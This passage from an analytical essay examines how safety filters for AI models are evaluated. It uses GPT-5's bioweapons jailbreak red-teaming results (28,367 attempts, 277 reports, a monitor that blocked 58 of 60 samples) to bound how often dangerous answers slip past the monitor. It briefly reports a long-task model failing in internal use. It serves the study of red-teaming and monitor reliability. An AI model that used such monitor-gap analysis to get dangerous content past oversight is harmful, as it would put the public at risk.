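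None of these reasons removes the need for evaluations that resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the failures. It now argues that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the distribution and length of tasks in deployment. That argument is about the model's behaviour, but it applies equally to the filter.

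### What a reader needs to calculate the residual rate

One of OpenAI's results for GPT-5 comes close to giving a reader enough information. Red-teamers on Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts to get answers about bioweapons and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted these into six groups of similar jailbreaks and reviewed ten examples from each. It found that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and the other two were not really harmful. The table compares this result with the items a reader would need.

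| What a report should state | What OpenAI gives for this result |
|---|---|
| The population of requests and the unit | 28,367 attempts against ten bioweapons rubrics, without saying whether an attempt is a message or a conversation |
| The guarded model and the safeguards that were on | GPT-5's main reasoning model; red-teamers met a block every four messages on average, but OpenAI doesn't specify which safeguards were active |
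| The number of failures | 277 submitted reports |
| The filter, its threshold and what it reads | The monitor that checks the model's responses, with no threshold |
| Which failures the filter judged | 60, ten from each group, without the size of each group |
| The number of misses | None, after removing two grading errors |
| The grader's error rates | Two false positives among 60 reports, and no estimate of the failures it overlooked |
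| How common such requests are in real use | Nothing |

The model failed on 277 of 28,367 attempts, or 0.98%. If the 58 real failures were a random sample of independent cases, finding no misses among them would put the monitor's miss rate below about 5%. Failures that the monitor misses would then occur in at most 0.98% × 5% of attempts, or about one in 2,000.

That limit is too optimistic if similar jailbreaks tend to get the same verdict. In the extreme case, where the monitor gives every jailbreak in a group the same verdict, the 58 failures provide only as much evidence as six independent ones. The upper limit on the miss rate then rises to 39%, and the limit on the residual rate to about one attempt in 260. Even these limits assume that the groups are equally common. If one group accounted for 200 of the 277 reports, its ten examples would rule out only miss rates above about 26% for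 that group, and only if they were independent.

To estimate how many dangerous answers reach users, a reader also needs the number of comparable attempts in real traffic. With 10,000 attempts a year, the two limits on the residual rate would allow about 5 and 38 dangerous answers to get through, rising to about 490 and 3,800 with a million attempts.
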